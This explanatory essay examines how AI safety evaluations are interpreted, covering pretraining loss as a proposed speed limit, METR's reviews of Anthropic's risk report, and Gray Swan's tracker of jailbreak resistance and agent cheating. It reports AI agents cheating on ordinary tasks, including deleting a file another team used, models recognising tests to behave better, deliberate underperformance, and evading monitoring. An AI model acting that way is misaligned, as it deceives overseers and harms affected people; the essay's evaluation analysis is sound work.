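The 8-point gain still matters to users. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, people who rely on it are better off, whatever caused the change, so a correlation of 0.8 doesn't make a test worthless. The correlation only undermines the claim that a developer's safety work produced the gain, or that safety is improving faster than ability. As with ability tests, mixing very weak and very strong models also inflates the correlations. Among models of nearly equal ability, differences in safety scores might have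 other causes.

Recent results on cheating fit that second objection. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet in tests by the security company Gray Swan, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable in 4.1%. But InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the strongest models, took the first seven places. To find out how much of the ranking reflects ability, someone would have to repeat the calculation by Ren and colleagues on all 20 models.

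### Using training loss as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers have long used this measure to decide how to train the next model. A related figure, perplexity, is easier to picture because a perplexity of 2 corresponds to guessing between two equally likely options.

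OpenAI published its own perplexity figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which other companies can't use. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that a change in how models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison between early and later models.

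Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper含 Anthropic's own loss curve and describes loss as an excellent research tool, but lists three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news account of the paper, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give these comparisons for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

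| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A loss figure puts no upper bound on what the finished product can do, so it gives the same kind of false reassurance as Model A did.

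The other two drawbacks concern incentives. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if limits covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

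Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think the measure could be gamed, for example by a company that builds a very capable model without the letter Z. They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than some alternatives. They add that Pachocki himself had named four weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of any link to tests that a developer could use to decide what to do.

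Loss was made for researchers planning a training run, and it supports claims about the pace of pretraining within one company. Showing that a given model is too weak to be dangerous requires testing the finished model. Kaplan therefore proposes tracking loss together with overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has a commercial stake in where any limit falls, but its main example uses OpenAI's published losses, and the ordering of GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

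凤凰网 also reports the paper's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, many of them far fewer. If developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, steadily stronger models will fall below a fixed threshold such as the EU's, and regulators will have to rely more on the benchmark criterion in Annex XIII.

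### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length for a reassuring conclusion. The first claim in its misalignment part is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report lists as limitations that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, which could let it behave better there than in ordinary use, much as Nvidia's driver did with 3DMark03.

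In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

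A safety judgement based on models' limited abilities holds only while those abilities stay limited. It also depends on the testers having found the limits, which the review could do little to confirm. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was designed to check an argument for the public's benefit and did not independently measure what the models can do. It supports the claim that informed outsiders found the conclusion plausible and the supporting case weak.

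METR later received much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets such a threshold below the point of danger to give itself time to act.

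Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's February 2026 report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests of AI research ability. METR judged at the time that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

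### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, takes a more open approach. The company writes its own 17 benchmarks, keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data, runs them on new models and publishes every result. According to InternetUA, the tracker is meant for AI developers who want shared standards and businesses choosing a model to deploy.

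Gray Swan also sells security products for AI, so it gains when customers worry about attacks. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December includes results for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of the company's own line of protected models. The company publishes an independence policy, and a ranking of other firms' models doesn't obviously favour any of them, but Gray Swan still chooses which hazards to measure.

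Two of the tests measure how well a model's safeguards resist people who try to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The published figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer can see that an attempt is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n.

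| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99% |

Real attempts to break a model's safeguards aren't independent. Someone who fails with one method may fail with all its variants, and someone who succeeds can repeat the method. In Gray Swan's figures for its public attack competitions, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, but together they succeeded 157,308 times. A claim that safeguards will hold has to be true for the best attacker, and an average over attempts is weak evidence about that person. Even a successful break only produces an answer, so anyone citing it as a cause for alarm also needs evidence that the answer would help someone do harm.

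The tracker's cheating test gives agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

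The argument for drawing a safety conclusion from such results, which Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that a model that cheats when the stakes are low will also cheat when they are high. This has some support from Anthropic research, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A rate of 62.8% is therefore reasonable cause for alarm about giving that model unsupervised work.

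A test that finds no cheating supports a much weaker conclusion than one that finds some. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no cheating in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. With 125 clean runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, the bound would be 2.4%. Showing that a model cheats less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 clean runs, and those runs would have to resemble the high-stakes work in question.

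### What turns a warning into a conclusion

Purpose-built safety evaluations are not a ready substitute for borrowed tests, though critics of borrowed tests sometimes write as if they were. The laboratory trial took a summer and 153 volunteers, and newer models were out by the time its results appeared in 2026. Gray Swan, by comparison, has run its chemical weapons test on 54 models. Purpose-built evaluations are also often secret, so outsiders can't repeat them to check whether the company tried hard. They can be gamed too, since a model may recognise the test and a developer may train against it.

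Cheap public tests are useful as a first screen, as long as nobody treats their results as final. Suppose that 5 of 100 models could cause a certain harm, and that a public exam flags all 5 along with 20 harmless ones. Only a fifth of the flagged models could cause the harm, but the expensive trials now have to cover 25 models instead of 100. The screen fails if it misses dangerous models, so the threshold for flagging a model should be low, and testers should try as hard as they can to bring out each model's full abilities.

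Before concluding from a warning that a model is dangerous, evaluators have to show that it has the ability outside the exam. The first step is to test the model on new questions and read the transcripts for cheating. After that, the best evidence comes from people attempting the task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes having novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and measuring how much more often those with the model succeed. For an agent that needs no human help, the equivalent test uses a realistic simulated network with no published solution.

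Testers who conclude that a model is not dangerous need to show that they tried hard to bring out its dangerous capabilities. They should use a version without safety refusals, give it the tools and attempts that a capable adversary would have, and report how much the score rose as they tried harder. If it was still rising when they stopped, they haven't found an upper bound. They should also check for deliberate underperformance, for instance by training the model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Outsiders need enough access to confirm these results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

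A reassuring conclusion also needs a date and a margin between the test results and the level of concern. If the strongest result is well below that level, the conclusion can still hold despite some error in the test and some improvement in users' methods. But it doesn't automatically apply to the next model. METR's judgement that the risk was low applied to the models Anthropic had in July 2026, and by November the company had released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record for overall capability.
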